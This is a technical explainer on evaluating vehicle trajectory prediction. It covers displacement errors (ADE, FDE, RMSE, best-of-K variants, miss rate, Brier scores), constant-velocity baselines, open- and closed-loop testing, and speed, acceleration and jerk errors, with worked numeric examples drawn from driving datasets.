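# Displacement, speed, acceleration and jerk errors as measures of vehicle trajectory prediction

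## The prediction task and the recorded path it is scored against

Vehicle trajectory prediction means forecasting where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds, given what sensors have observed so far. A trajectory is a sequence of positions, each with a time. A path has no timing, so two cars that take the same bend at different speeds can share a path but have different trajectories. Automated driving systems depend on these forecasts. Researchers compare forecasting methods by running them on recorded traffic and measuring how much each forecast differs from what the vehicle did next.

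Two common scores measure position error. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean straight-line distance between predicted and recorded positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last predicted point. Three more scores compare the predicted speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with the recorded values. The five scores are a working combination, not an official standard.

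### What a predictor receives and returns

*Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as estimating a conditional probability. Let X be the states of all the road users in a scene over the past few seconds. A state includes at least a position, and often speed, heading and acceleration. Let I be whatever else is available about the place: a lane-level map, traffic signals and fixed obstacles. The past motion is required, but the map is optional. The predictor combines X and I into C = X ∪ I and estimates P(Y | C), the probability of each possible set of future states Y.

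Argoverse 2 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), for example, is a public collection of driving data from six US cities. Its forecasting part contains 250,000 scenarios cut from the logs of a self-driving fleet, each 11 s long with 10 samples per second (10 Hz). The input is a lane map and the first 5 s of position, velocity and heading for every road user that the recording car tracked. The other 6 s are the horizon, which is how far ahead the prediction must reach. At a sampling interval Δt of 0.1 s, one predicted trajectory is therefore a list of 60 positions.

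According to Dai and colleagues, simple physical extrapolation, such as assuming that the car keeps its present velocity, is useful for about one second, while learned predictors typically forecast 3 to 6 s ahead. Beyond the first second or so, the outcome depends on what the driver decides, which the car's past motion does not determine. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left, where the path up to the junction is the same whichever way the car then goes.

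When a vehicle could go straight on or turn left, a predictor that must return one trajectory may average the two, which can produce a route that no driver would take. Many benchmarks therefore accept several trajectories. In the main challenge on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a model returns six trajectories for each road user, with a likelihood for each (*MotionLM*, 2023).

 

The scorer then usually keeps the trajectory nearest to the recording, a choice that is only possible once the future is known.

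### Two uses of the same scores

The older use is forecasting the motion of other people's vehicles. A planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the car's own motion, uses these forecasts to discard any course that might end in a collision with one of those vehicles. If the forecast for the car in the next lane is wrong, the planner may choose to pull out into a gap that is about to close. In this use, the error is the difference between the other car's actual motion and its predicted motion.

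The second use concerns the car's own motion. An end-to-end driving model maps sensor data to a driving action or a planned trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise that whole mapping for the final driving output. One example, Alpamayo 1, takes camera images, a text prompt and 1.6 s of the car's own past motion, and returns 64 future points that cover 6.4 s (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) presents a smaller model that proposes six candidate trajectories over the same horizon from two seconds of single-camera video. Researchers score these trajectories with ADE too, against the one that the human or automated driver took.

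The error is calculated the same way, but it no longer means the same thing. A proposal that departs from the log may be worse than what the driver did, equally good, or better. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, object to ADE for this reason, since it compares a proposal with a single recorded future when several would have been reasonable. Goldshmidt and colleagues raise a more serious case: a model that learns only to match drivers gets as much credit for matching one who crashed as for matching one who braked.

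### Where recorded trajectories come from

Each prediction is scored against the trajectory that the log records after the moment of prediction, so nobody has to label the correct answer by hand. Researchers often call this recorded trajectory "ground truth", but it is itself the output of sensors and tracking software.

Most of the large datasets come from instrumented cars. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe how they produced the vehicle tracks in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset from laser scans (lidar). A detector proposed a box around each object in each scan, a tracker linked the boxes from scan to scan, and a refinement network adjusted each object's boxes using every scan that showed the object. They did this after the drive, using large models and later scans, because software that runs in real time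 as the car drives produces rougher tracks. Some gaps remain where one vehicle hides another, and a flag marks the time steps that have no valid measurement.

Filming from a drone avoids most of this occlusion. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed six sites in Taiwan from 100 to 120 m up, at 25 or 30 frames per second, and obtained about 65,400 tracks from 17.5 hours of video. Their software corrects lens distortion, stabilizes the video, detects and classifies the road users, and links the detections into tracks. A Kalman filter, which predicts an object's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, fills small gaps. The tracks are then smoothed and go through two rounds of automatic and manual checks. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports a median position error of 4.8 cm for a similar drone dataset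 of about 177,000 trajectories. That error is measured against boxes that people drew on the same footage, so it would not reveal a mistake shared by the boxes and the tracks. The tracker used for this dataset also calculates velocity from changes in position, so position errors carry over into the recorded speed.

Fixed cameras can watch one stretch of road for months. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), by Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, describes a system near Nashville with 276 cameras on 40 tall poles along 6.75 km of freeway. The height means vehicles hide one another less often, but the poles can sway in strong wind. The system's tracks also break, so one vehicle may appear in the data as several, and *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) warns against using them to study how one car follows another over a long distance. *LoRFT* (2026) documents the same fault with other highway cameras,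 where automatic tracks end while a person can still make out the vehicle. NGSIM, an older and widely used American dataset filmed from tall buildings, had worse problems. *The highD Dataset* (2018) recounts that earlier researchers found collisions in it that never happened, along with physically illogical speeds and accelerations. Such noise distorts some of the five scores more than others.

Sampling rates and horizons vary considerably between datasets. The table compares the two forecasting datasets with two that concern the car's own trajectory, Waymo's end-to-end dataset and NAVSIM. *NoRD* (2026) summarises the NAVSIM task.

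| Dataset | Whose motion | Size | Rate | Horizon | Recorded points in the horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 forecasting | Other road users | 250,000 scenarios, 763 h | 10 Hz | 6 s | 60 | Wilson and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | Other road users | About 104,000 scenes, 574 h | 10 Hz | 8 s | 80 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Waymo end-to-end | The car's own | 4,021 segments | 4 Hz | 5 s | 20 | Xu and colleagues |
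| NAVSIM | The car's own | 120 h | 2 Hz | 4 s | 8 | *NoRD* |

An ADE of one metre therefore reflects different performance over 4 s than over 8 s, and on easy scenes than on hard ones. Cars mostly drive straight at a steady speed, so both forecasting teams searched their logs for turns, merges and close interactions. Xu and colleagues went further, keeping situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Difficult scenes still seldom involve crashes, and Goldshmidt and colleagues describe the recordings behind the usual trajectory benchmarks as almost entirely safe, routine driving.

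### Speed, acceleration and jerk in one braking car

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road when the driver presses the brake. The deceleration rises evenly from zero to 4 m/s² over one second, and the driver then holds the pedal steady for two more seconds.

Speed is the rate at which position changes. It falls from 20 to 18 m/s in the first second, as the braking builds, and from 18 to 10 m/s over the next two seconds of steady braking. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. It falls from 0 to −4 m/s² in the first second and stays there. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch when the driver brakes suddenly. It is −4 m/s³ during the first second and zero for the next two.

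After three seconds the car has travelled 47.3 m. A prediction based on a constant speed of 20 m/s would have put it at 60 m, nearly 13 m too far along the road.

Many predictors output only positions, so the scorer must calculate speed, acceleration and jerk from the differences between them. Speed requires two successive positions, acceleration three and jerk four. At 10 Hz, four positions span 0.3 s, which is short enough to capture the build-up of braking. At 2 Hz they span 1.5 s, which is longer than the build-up lasted, so the calculation mixes the onset of braking with the motion before or after it. Some models work in the opposite direction. For example, the model by Goldshmidt and colleagues outputs accelerations and curvatures, then integrates them step by step to get positions.

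### The L1 and L2 norms

A norm expresses the size of a difference as a single number. Suppose a predicted point lies 3 m ahead of the recorded one and 4 m to its left. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5 m. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute offsets, 3 + 4 = 7 m. Rotating the axes so that one runs through both points reduces the L1 norm to 5 m but leaves the L2 norm unchanged. L2 is therefore the natural choice for position, where the direction of the axes is arbitrary.

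Speed at a given instant is a single number, so the L1 and L2 norms of its error are equal. If the predicted speed is 12 m/s and the recorded speed is 10 m/s, both norms give 2 m/s. The L1 error on speed is the mean of these absolute differences over the horizon, and the L1 errors on acceleration and jerk along the road are calculated the same way. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025) reports an L1 position error alongside ADE and describes it as less sensitive to outliers. This is true compared with squared errors, but not compared with ADE, which averages the distances without squaring them. A point that is ten times as far off counts ten times as much in both the L1 error and ADE.

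### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All five scores belong to open-loop evaluation, in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next. If an end-to-end model steers slightly too far left, the next camera image still comes from the log, with the car in the middle of its lane, so the mistake never grows. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery among the things that open-loop tests cannot measure. In closed-loop evaluation, the output steers a vehicle in a simulator or on a road, the next image shows the view from its new position, and other cars may respond. Some tests fall between the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car under test moves freely and receives simulated images, while all other road users repeat their recorded motion without reacting to it. In simulated closed-loop tests,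 the other drivers may behave unrealistically. Tests of forecasts for other road users have a similar limitation to open-loop driving tests. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmarks usually test the predictor alone, on clean inputs, with no planner acting on its output.

Open-loop scores remain popular because they are easy to compute and reproduce. Yet *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores. Adding speed, acceleration and jerk gives a fuller comparison with the log, but errors of this kind still "quantify agreement with one recorded outcome", as *VehDyn* (2026) puts it. Safety concerns what happens to people when a car acts on a prediction, so it is unclear how much anyone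 can conclude about safety from a low error.

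## ADE and FDE: measuring error in position

### The formulas on a five-point trajectory

Let s_t be the recorded position at time step t, ŝ_t the predicted position, and T the number of predicted points. The two scores are:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖₂, summed over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖ŝ_T − s_T‖₂

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for straight-line (L2) distance. Both scores are in metres, and lower is better. The sum starts at t = 1 because the car's position at t = 0 is already known. To score a whole dataset, researchers average each score over all the vehicles.

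Suppose a car drives straight along the x axis at 10 m/s, and a predictor forecasts one position per second for five seconds. In prediction A, the car goes slightly too fast and then drifts left into the next lane.

| Time | Recorded position (m) | Prediction A (m) | Too far ahead (m) | Too far left (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (21, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
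| 3 s | (30, 0) | (32, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 s | (40, 0) | (42.4, 1.8) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 5 s | (50, 0) | (53, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

ADE is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 5) / 5 = 2.2 m, and FDE is 5 m.

### From pedestrians to cars

Both scores come from pedestrian research. In their survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) trace ADE to a 2009 paper by Pellegrini and colleagues. The recordings from that paper and a 2007 set total less than an hour of footage, but they are still the main benchmark for pedestrian forecasting. In 2016 Alahi and colleagues used ADE to show that a neural network predicted pedestrians' movements better than the older Social Force Model, which treats people as particles drawn towards goals and pushed away from obstacles. The survey attributes FDE to this 2016 paper in a table, but attributes both scores to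 Pellegrini and colleagues in its text. Versions of the scores for several predicted trajectories followed in 2017, and the miss rate came in 2019 with Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2.

Research on highway traffic usually reported root mean square error (RMSE) instead. *Hierarchical Motion Encoder-Decoder Network for Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) compares one model with methods from both fields. It mostly uses ADE and FDE, but adds RMSE to allow comparison with earlier vehicle results. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes ADE and FDE as the most popular scores for trajectory prediction.

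### RMSE and L1 variants

RMSE squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. For prediction A it is √(39/5) = 2.79 m. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers instead average L1 distances and call the result mean absolute error, which is 2.84 m for prediction A. Prediction A's average error is therefore 2.2, 2.79 or 2.84 m, depending on the formula.

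RMSE also has two meanings. *AI2-Active Safety* pools all time steps and vehicles into one figure. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (Mercat, El Zoghby et al., 2019) calculates a separate RMSE at each moment, across more than 1.5 million test sequences. Its RMSE at 5 s is closer in meaning to FDE than to ADE, but is not the same as FDE. For the same constant-velocity predictions, the paper reports an RMSE of 6.70 m at 5 s and a mean final error of 4.99 m. A reader who saw these two figures in separate papers might conclude that one model was 25% more accurate than the other.

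The gap between RMSE and mean error depends on how much the errors vary. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the mean error plus the variance, so these final errors have a standard deviation of about 4.5 m. RMSE can therefore never be lower than the mean of the same errors, whatever the method, and only the size of the gap is informative. *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (2019) nevertheless treats an ADE below the RMSE as a sign that a method predicts more extreme cases. It also calculates "ADE" separately at each time step, and only for position along the road, so a figure labelled ADE may not use the usual formula.

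### Why horizon and sampling rate matter

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake at 1 m/s², but its predicted speed stays at 20 m/s. After t seconds the predicted position is ½t² metres too far ahead, which is 8 m at 4 s and 32 m at 8 s. With ten points per second, the same prediction has an ADE of 2.8 m over a 4 s horizon and 10.9 m over an 8 s horizon.

The sampling rate also changes ADE, even over a fixed horizon. Over 4 s, this prediction has an ADE of 2.77 m at 10 Hz, 3.19 m at 2 Hz and 3.75 m at 1 Hz. At 1 Hz the first point comes after a full second, so the average leaves out the small errors just after the start. FDE is 8 m at all three rates.

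Published studies differ on both settings. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets* (Westny, Olofsson and Frisk, 2024) lists 15 studies that used drone recordings, with sampling intervals from 0.08 to 1 s and horizons from 2.4 to 6 s. Six of them use points 0.2 s apart, 3 s of observation and 5 s of prediction, which the paper proposes as the standard. Until researchers agree on a standard, a comparison of two models is only sound if someone reruns both on the same vehicles with the same settings.

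### What the two scores leave out

ADE can be low even when a forecast fails near the end. A 6 s forecast at 10 Hz that is perfect for 5 s and then drifts steadily away, ending 6 m from the recorded position, has an ADE of only 0.55 m. FDE depends only on the final point, so it does not measure earlier errors. A forecast in which the car swings into the oncoming lane and returns has an FDE of zero if it ends at the recorded position.

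The two scores can therefore rank two predictions in opposite orders. Prediction B, for the same car, stays in the correct lane but is 3 m too far ahead at every point.

| Prediction | Errors at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | **2.2** | 5 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** |

A has the lower ADE and B has the lower FDE. A would be better for planning whether to pull out in the next two seconds, and B for planning that depends on which lane the car will be in after five seconds.

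Neither ADE nor FDE separates error along the road from error across it. At 10 m/s, a 3 m error along the road means the car arrives 0.3 s early or late. A 3 m error across the road puts most of the car in the next lane, since highway lanes are commonly 3.5 to 4.5 m wide (*A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios*, 2021). Both errors count as 3 m, and which one is more dangerous depends on where the other vehicles are.

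Westny and colleagues' software includes a score that partly separates the two. Average path displacement error is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest recorded point, regardless of time. If prediction B had ten points per second, nearly all of them would coincide with the recorded point three steps later. Its path error would be 0.12 m and its ADE 3 m, which shows that B has the right route but the wrong timing. With one point per second, the method fails because the recorded points are 10 m apart and the nearest is still 3 m away.

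### Scoring several futures

When a predictor returns K trajectories, minFDE is the smallest of the K final errors:

minFDE = min over k of ‖ŝ_T^k − s_T‖₂

minADE is the corresponding minimum for average error. In driving benchmarks K is usually 6, while researchers on pedestrians often use 20. If a model returns more than K trajectories, the scorer keeps the K with the highest probabilities, according to Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* explains the purpose as a practical one, to allow comparison between models that return one trajectory and models that return several.

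Definitions of minADE differ. Suppose K is 2 and the predictor returns both A and B. The minFDE is 3 m, from B. Yao takes the lowest ADE regardless of FDE, which gives 2.2 m, from A. Wang et al. and Westny et al. use the ADE of the trajectory that ends closest to the recording, which gives 3 m, also from B. An advantage of their rule is that both scores describe the same trajectory.

**Miss rate** is the share of vehicles for which none of the K trajectories ends within a set distance of the recorded endpoint, commonly 2 m. A and B are both misses. An error of 2.1 m counts the same as one of 40 m. A fixed limit is also stricter for fast cars. At 30 m/s, a speed error of little more than 1% adds up to 2 m in 5 s. The Waymo benchmark therefore uses limits that grow with the vehicle's speed, with separate limits along and across the direction of travel. Finet and colleagues give another definition,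 the share of predicted points across all K trajectories that fall outside the limit. That figure can be high even when one of the trajectories is perfect.

None of these scores depends on which trajectory the model considered likely. **Brier-minFDE** adds a charge for putting a low probability p on the best trajectory:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

If the best trajectory ends 1.5 m from the recording, brier-minFDE is 1.51 when p is 0.9 and 2.31 when p is 0.1. The penalty is at most 1, so it can change the ranking of models whose minFDE is a metre or two but has little effect when errors are around 10 m. Brier-minADE adds the same penalty to minADE. Wang and colleagues also describe a logarithmic version, p-minFDE, which adds −log p up to a cap of about 3, assuming natural logarithms and a probability threshold of 0.05.

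Westny and colleagues print a formula for the Brier score that multiplies the distance by (1 − p)² instead of adding (1 − p)² to it. Under that formula, a model that put all its probability on a trajectory ending 10 m from the true endpoint would score zero, the best possible score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### How minFDE falls as K grows

Suppose a car is equally likely to stop at any point in the next 24 m of road, and the predictor has no other information. The best single prediction is the midpoint. Multiple predictions can be spread evenly over the 24 m.

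| K | Average error of the nearest guess, or minFDE (m) | Average error of the best guess that anyone could pick in advance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

The predictor with 20 guesses knows no more about the car than the predictor with one, but its minFDE is 20 times lower.

Mercat and colleagues found much the same effect on real traffic. Without further training, they made six versions of each forecast from their constant-velocity model, all with the same heading but with speeds spread around the estimated one with a standard deviation of 10%. At 5 s, the original single forecast had a mean final error of 4.99 m. The six versions had a minFDE of 2.28 m, and the miss rate fell from 71% to 30%. The most probable of the six had a final error of 5.14 m, slightly worse than the original, and the probability-weighted mean of all six errors was 6.99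 m.

The 30% miss rate was also lower than the 44% for a learned model that predicted six manoeuvres. The researchers present this as a strong argument against defining manoeuvres by hand. It is at least as good an argument against relying on the miss rate, because six arbitrary speeds beat a trained network on it. But the six-way forecast's negative log-likelihood rose from 4.44 to 5.39, which is worse, because this measure is lower when a model gives a higher probability density to what happened.

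Comparing one model's best-of-six score with another's single forecast can reverse the conclusion about which is more accurate. *CAMNet* (Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia, 2025) trains a neural network to forecast vehicles' movements from the position messages that some cars broadcast to one another. It concludes that, after further training on such messages, the network surpasses the constant-velocity model. The network's ADE was lower only when the best of its six trajectories was scored, at 7.36 m against 7.56 m for constant velocity's one trajectory. When the network also returned one trajectory, its ADE was 13.65 m.

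Finet and colleagues recommend plotting the score against K instead of reporting it at one value of K. The plot would show how soon extra trajectories stop improving the score. They also suggest setting K to the number of trajectories a planner has time to process, which may be nearer 5 than 20.

### Best of K or average of K

The case for best-of-K is that several futures are possible and the log contains only one. Suppose that 60% of cars at a junction go straight on and 40% turn left, and that the two routes end 30 m apart. An accurate model that draws 20 samples will have 12 going straight on and 8 turning left. Whichever way the car goes, some samples end in the right place, so minFDE is zero. A model with all 20 samples going straight on has a minFDE of 30 m whenever a car turns left, which is an average of 12 m over all cars. So minFDE correctly favours the model that allows for both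 routes.

Averaging the error over all 20 samples reverses the ranking. The accurate model has an average final error of 14.4 m, because some of its samples follow the wrong route whichever route the car takes. The model that never predicts a left turn still scores 12 m. Training or selecting models by this average therefore favors those that omit the less likely route, even though a planner needs to account for it.

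Some researchers still use the average. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (January 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing by drone for a year and recorded 50 crashes. They extracted 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around the crashed vehicles. In 79.4% of these, at least one driver in the next lane refused to give way, so the outcome depended heavily on other people's decisions. The researchers' model samples 20 possible trajectories for each lane change, and they report the mean ADE and FDE of all 20. They reject the minimum because nobody can identify the best trajectory in advance, and because it rewards occasional "lucky" samples.

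This objection to the minimum is sound, but the average does not reflect how a planner uses predictions either. A planner can weigh all the samples instead of picking one at random, and can leave room for an unlikely trajectory that would end in a collision. Mercat and colleagues regard the minimum as too optimistic, and both the weighted average and the error of the most probable trajectory as too pessimistic, so together these measures bound the error without characterising it. A reasonable compromise is to report the error of the most probable trajectory alongside the best-of-six score, and Argoverse 2 already provides for both K = 1 and K = 6. The first score shows how accurate the most probable trajectory is, and the second shows whether any of the six was close to the recorded future. Neither score assesses the remaining trajectories, some of which may be impossible for a real car to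 follow.

### The constant-velocity baseline

A score in metres means little without something to compare it with. The usual reference is a forecast that the car will keep its present speed and direction:

ŝ_t = s_0 + v · tΔt

Here s_0 is the last observed position and v is the estimated velocity. The model needs no map or training data. A neural network that is no more accurate than this model has learned nothing useful about that traffic.

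The estimate of v matters because a weak baseline makes every learned model look better. Mercat and colleagues complain that papers report results for "constant velocity" without enough detail to reproduce them. For Argoverse 2, with the same 6 s horizon, published ADEs for this baseline include 2.33, 4.40 and 7.75 m. The highest figure comes from the dataset's own paper. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), who obtained 4.40 m in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, suspect that the dataset's creators averaged the velocity over the full 5 s of history, which gives the wrong speed for a car that has just slowed for a junction. When they tried this on vehicles from their own validation data, ADE rose from 4.65 to 8.35 m. Grasselli and colleagues, who report 2.33 m, took the velocity from the last two points, as Gadzhiev and Morochko did. The remaining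 difference probably comes from the choice of vehicles, since Grasselli and colleagues note that many in their data were stationary or crawling, and those are easy to forecast.

Constant velocity is sometimes hard to beat. On NGSIM, Mercat and colleagues report that the final error at 5 s was 4.99 m for constant velocity and 4.56 m for their own neural network, with a miss rate of 71% for both. On Argoverse 2, Grasselli and colleagues found that constant velocity had a lower ADE (2.33 m) than CAMNet (3.01 m) when each returned one trajectory, though a simpler network did better than either (2.01 m). When they applied the same networks to the broadcast messages without retraining, constant velocity did best. After retraining, the simpler network's ADE fell from 7.98 to 4.20 m, and it did best by a wide margin.

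*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned predictors on simulated traffic around an emergency vehicle, and none beat a constant-velocity model on average. It used published models without retraining them and covered only seven scenes of 25 to 45 s. The result suggests that learned models transfer poorly to unfamiliar traffic, though they might still be able to learn it.

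### Learned and kinematic predictors at reduced observation frequency

Cars that broadcast their positions do so one to ten times a second, while most predictors train on data at a fixed rate. In November 2026, Gadzhiev and Morochko tested whether a learned model keeps its advantage over simple kinematic models when it receives fewer observations. They took the 5 s history of one road user in each Argoverse 2 scenario and thinned it from 50 points (10 Hz) to 25, 10 and 5 points (5, 2 and 1 Hz). They kept all 60 future points, so the ADEs at different input rates are comparable.

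The learned model was a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. It received no map or information about neighbouring vehicles, and it returned one trajectory. The researchers trained it on 50,000 scenarios, ten times at each rate with different random starting values, and tested it on 24,984 others. They also gave the version trained at 10 Hz sparse histories with the gaps filled by straight-line interpolation. The constant-velocity model used the last two observations, and a constant-acceleration model used the last three. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before training.

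| Model | ADE at 10 Hz (m) | 5 Hz | 2 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for each rate | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.75 |
| Network trained at 10 Hz, gaps filled | same network | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.18 |
| Constant velocity | 4.40 | 4.47 | 4.71 | 5.09 |
| Constant acceleration | 10.24 | 8.05 | 6.68 | 5.98 |

The network's error grew by 3% at 5 Hz and by 20% at 1 Hz, but it remained lower than the constant-velocity model's error at every rate. The researchers had expected the network's advantage on straight roads to fall below 5% at 2 Hz and 1 Hz, but it was about 27% at both, similar to its advantage on turns. They suggest that "straight" driving includes cars that brake for a junction or pull away from a stop, where the network may have learned typical changes of speed. They did not test this explanation.

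For pedestrians, however, the network's ADE was higher than that of constant velocity, by 8% at 10 Hz and 24% at 1 Hz. Vehicles made up 92% of the test set and presumably a similar share of the training data, so errors on pedestrians would have had little influence on what the network learned.

Constant acceleration is the only model that improved with fewer observations. It estimates acceleration by dividing small differences in position by the square of the time between points. At 10 Hz this turns a few centimetres of measurement error into a large false acceleration, and at 1 Hz the same error has a hundredth of the effect. An error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time, which makes FDE about three times ADE, whereas an error in speed alone makes it about twice. The model's scores at 10 Hz fit this explanation, with an FDE of 30.44 m, 2.97 times its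 ADE.

Some of these differences barely showed in the miss rate. Between 10 Hz and 1 Hz, it rose from 80.6% to 84.0% for the network and from 85.2% to 86.5% for the constant-velocity model. It had little room to rise because most forecasts already missed by more than 2 m.

The study tested one small network on one set of difficult urban scenes, whereas real messages arrive at irregular intervals, and some are delayed or lost. The researchers revised their plan three times before the main runs. In one important revision, they gave the network the change in position between points as well as the positions, because it had not learned to use the vehicle's velocity from the positions alone. They say the model is not ready for safe use in a planner. A larger model with a map would make smaller errors, but it might lose more or less accuracy as observations become less frequent.

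### Speed, acceleration and jerk errors for K trajectories

Researchers have no settled rule for calculating the errors in speed, acceleration and jerk when a model returns several trajectories. They could use the trajectory with the lowest ADE, the most probable one, or all of them. Suppose a model returns trajectory P, with a probability of 0.3 and an ADE of 1 m, and trajectory Q, with a probability of 0.7 and an ADE of 1.3 m. The jerk error is 6 m/s³ if researchers use the trajectory with the lowest ADE, P, but 0.8 m/s³ if they use the most probable one, Q.

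| Rule | ADE (m) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory with the lowest ADE (P) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Most probable trajectory (Q) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Average weighted by probability | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Lowest value of each score | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last rule is misleading, since neither trajectory has both an ADE of 1 m and a jerk error of 0.8 m/s³. Using the trajectory with the lowest ADE takes all five scores from the same trajectory, but nobody could have chosen that trajectory in advance, and it can be close in position without moving smoothly. A planner could identify the most probable trajectory, but if that trajectory goes straight on and the car turns left, its speed error mostly reflects the wrong route rather than how realistic the predicted motion was. Averaging over all K trajectories has the same problem for every trajectory that takes a different route from the car.

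For now, a paper that reports these errors should state which trajectory they describe. Reporting them for both the most probable trajectory and the one with the lowest ADE takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two would show that the result depends on the rule used to choose the trajectory.

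## Speed, acceleration and jerk errors: measuring error in motion

ADE and FDE compare predicted and recorded positions one at a time, so neither depends on how the car moves from one predicted point to the next. A forecast can stay within 10 cm of the recording and still show the car braking and accelerating hard every second. The L1 errors on speed, acceleration and jerk are sensitive to this fault. They are together called the dynamic-consistency errors, though several benchmarks use "dynamic consistency" for other measures.

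### Calculating the errors from positions

On a straight road, s_t is the distance along the road, and repeated subtraction gives the other three quantities:

v_t = (s_t − s_{t−1}) / Δt

a_t = (v_t − v_{t−1}) / Δt = (s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}) / Δt²

j_t = (a_t − a_{t−1}) / Δt = (s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}) / Δt³

In symbols, the three L1 errors are:

speed error = (1/N) Σ |v̂_t − v_t|, in m/s

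acceleration error = (1/N) Σ |â_t − a_t|, in m/s²

jerk error = (1/N) Σ |ĵ_t − j_t|, in m/s³

N is the number of values we can calculate from the positions, and it falls by one with each subtraction. In the example below, a car passes 0 m at the start, and the log records its position once per second for four seconds. The driver brakes harder and harder, but the predicted car brakes gently throughout.

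| Quantity | Recorded | Predicted | Absolute differences | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 10, 20, 29, 36 | 10, 19, 27, 34 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.25 (ADE) |
| Speed (m/s) | 10, 10, 9, 7 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0, −1, −2 | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The scorer also has to decide whether to start the subtraction at the last observed positions or at the first predicted point. If a forecast has exactly the right motion but places every point 0.2 m too far forward, all three errors are zero when the scorer uses only predicted points. If the scorer includes the last observed positions, the forecast begins with a 0.2 m jump. At 10 Hz over 3 s, that jump produces mean errors of 0.07 m/s in speed, 1.3 m/s² in acceleration and 27 m/s³ in jerk. Including the observed positions is reasonable when a planner would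 act on the jump, but two papers that differ on this can report very different jerk errors for the same model.

### Speed and velocity

Speed is a single number, while velocity also has a direction. Once the road bends, there are two possible errors:

speed error at time t = | ‖v̂_t‖ − ‖v_t‖ |

velocity error at time t = ‖v̂_t − v_t‖₂

The speed error is never larger than the velocity error. If a car travels at 20 m/s and the forecast has the right speed but a heading 10° off, the speed error is zero and the velocity error is 3.5 m/s. A forecast that has the car take the wrong turn at the right speed also has no speed error.

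Acceleration has the same ambiguity. A car going round a bend of 25 m radius at a steady 10 m/s has zero acceleration if acceleration means the rate of change of speed, but an acceleration of v²/r = 4 m/s² towards the centre of the bend if it means the rate of change of velocity. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) use both definitions in *ScenePilot-4K*. They label a car as braking or accelerating when its speed changes at a rate of at least 0.15 m/s², and they use the second difference of its positions to reject reconstructed trajectories with abrupt changes. Each definition suits its purpose, but acceleration errors calculated with different definitions are not comparable.

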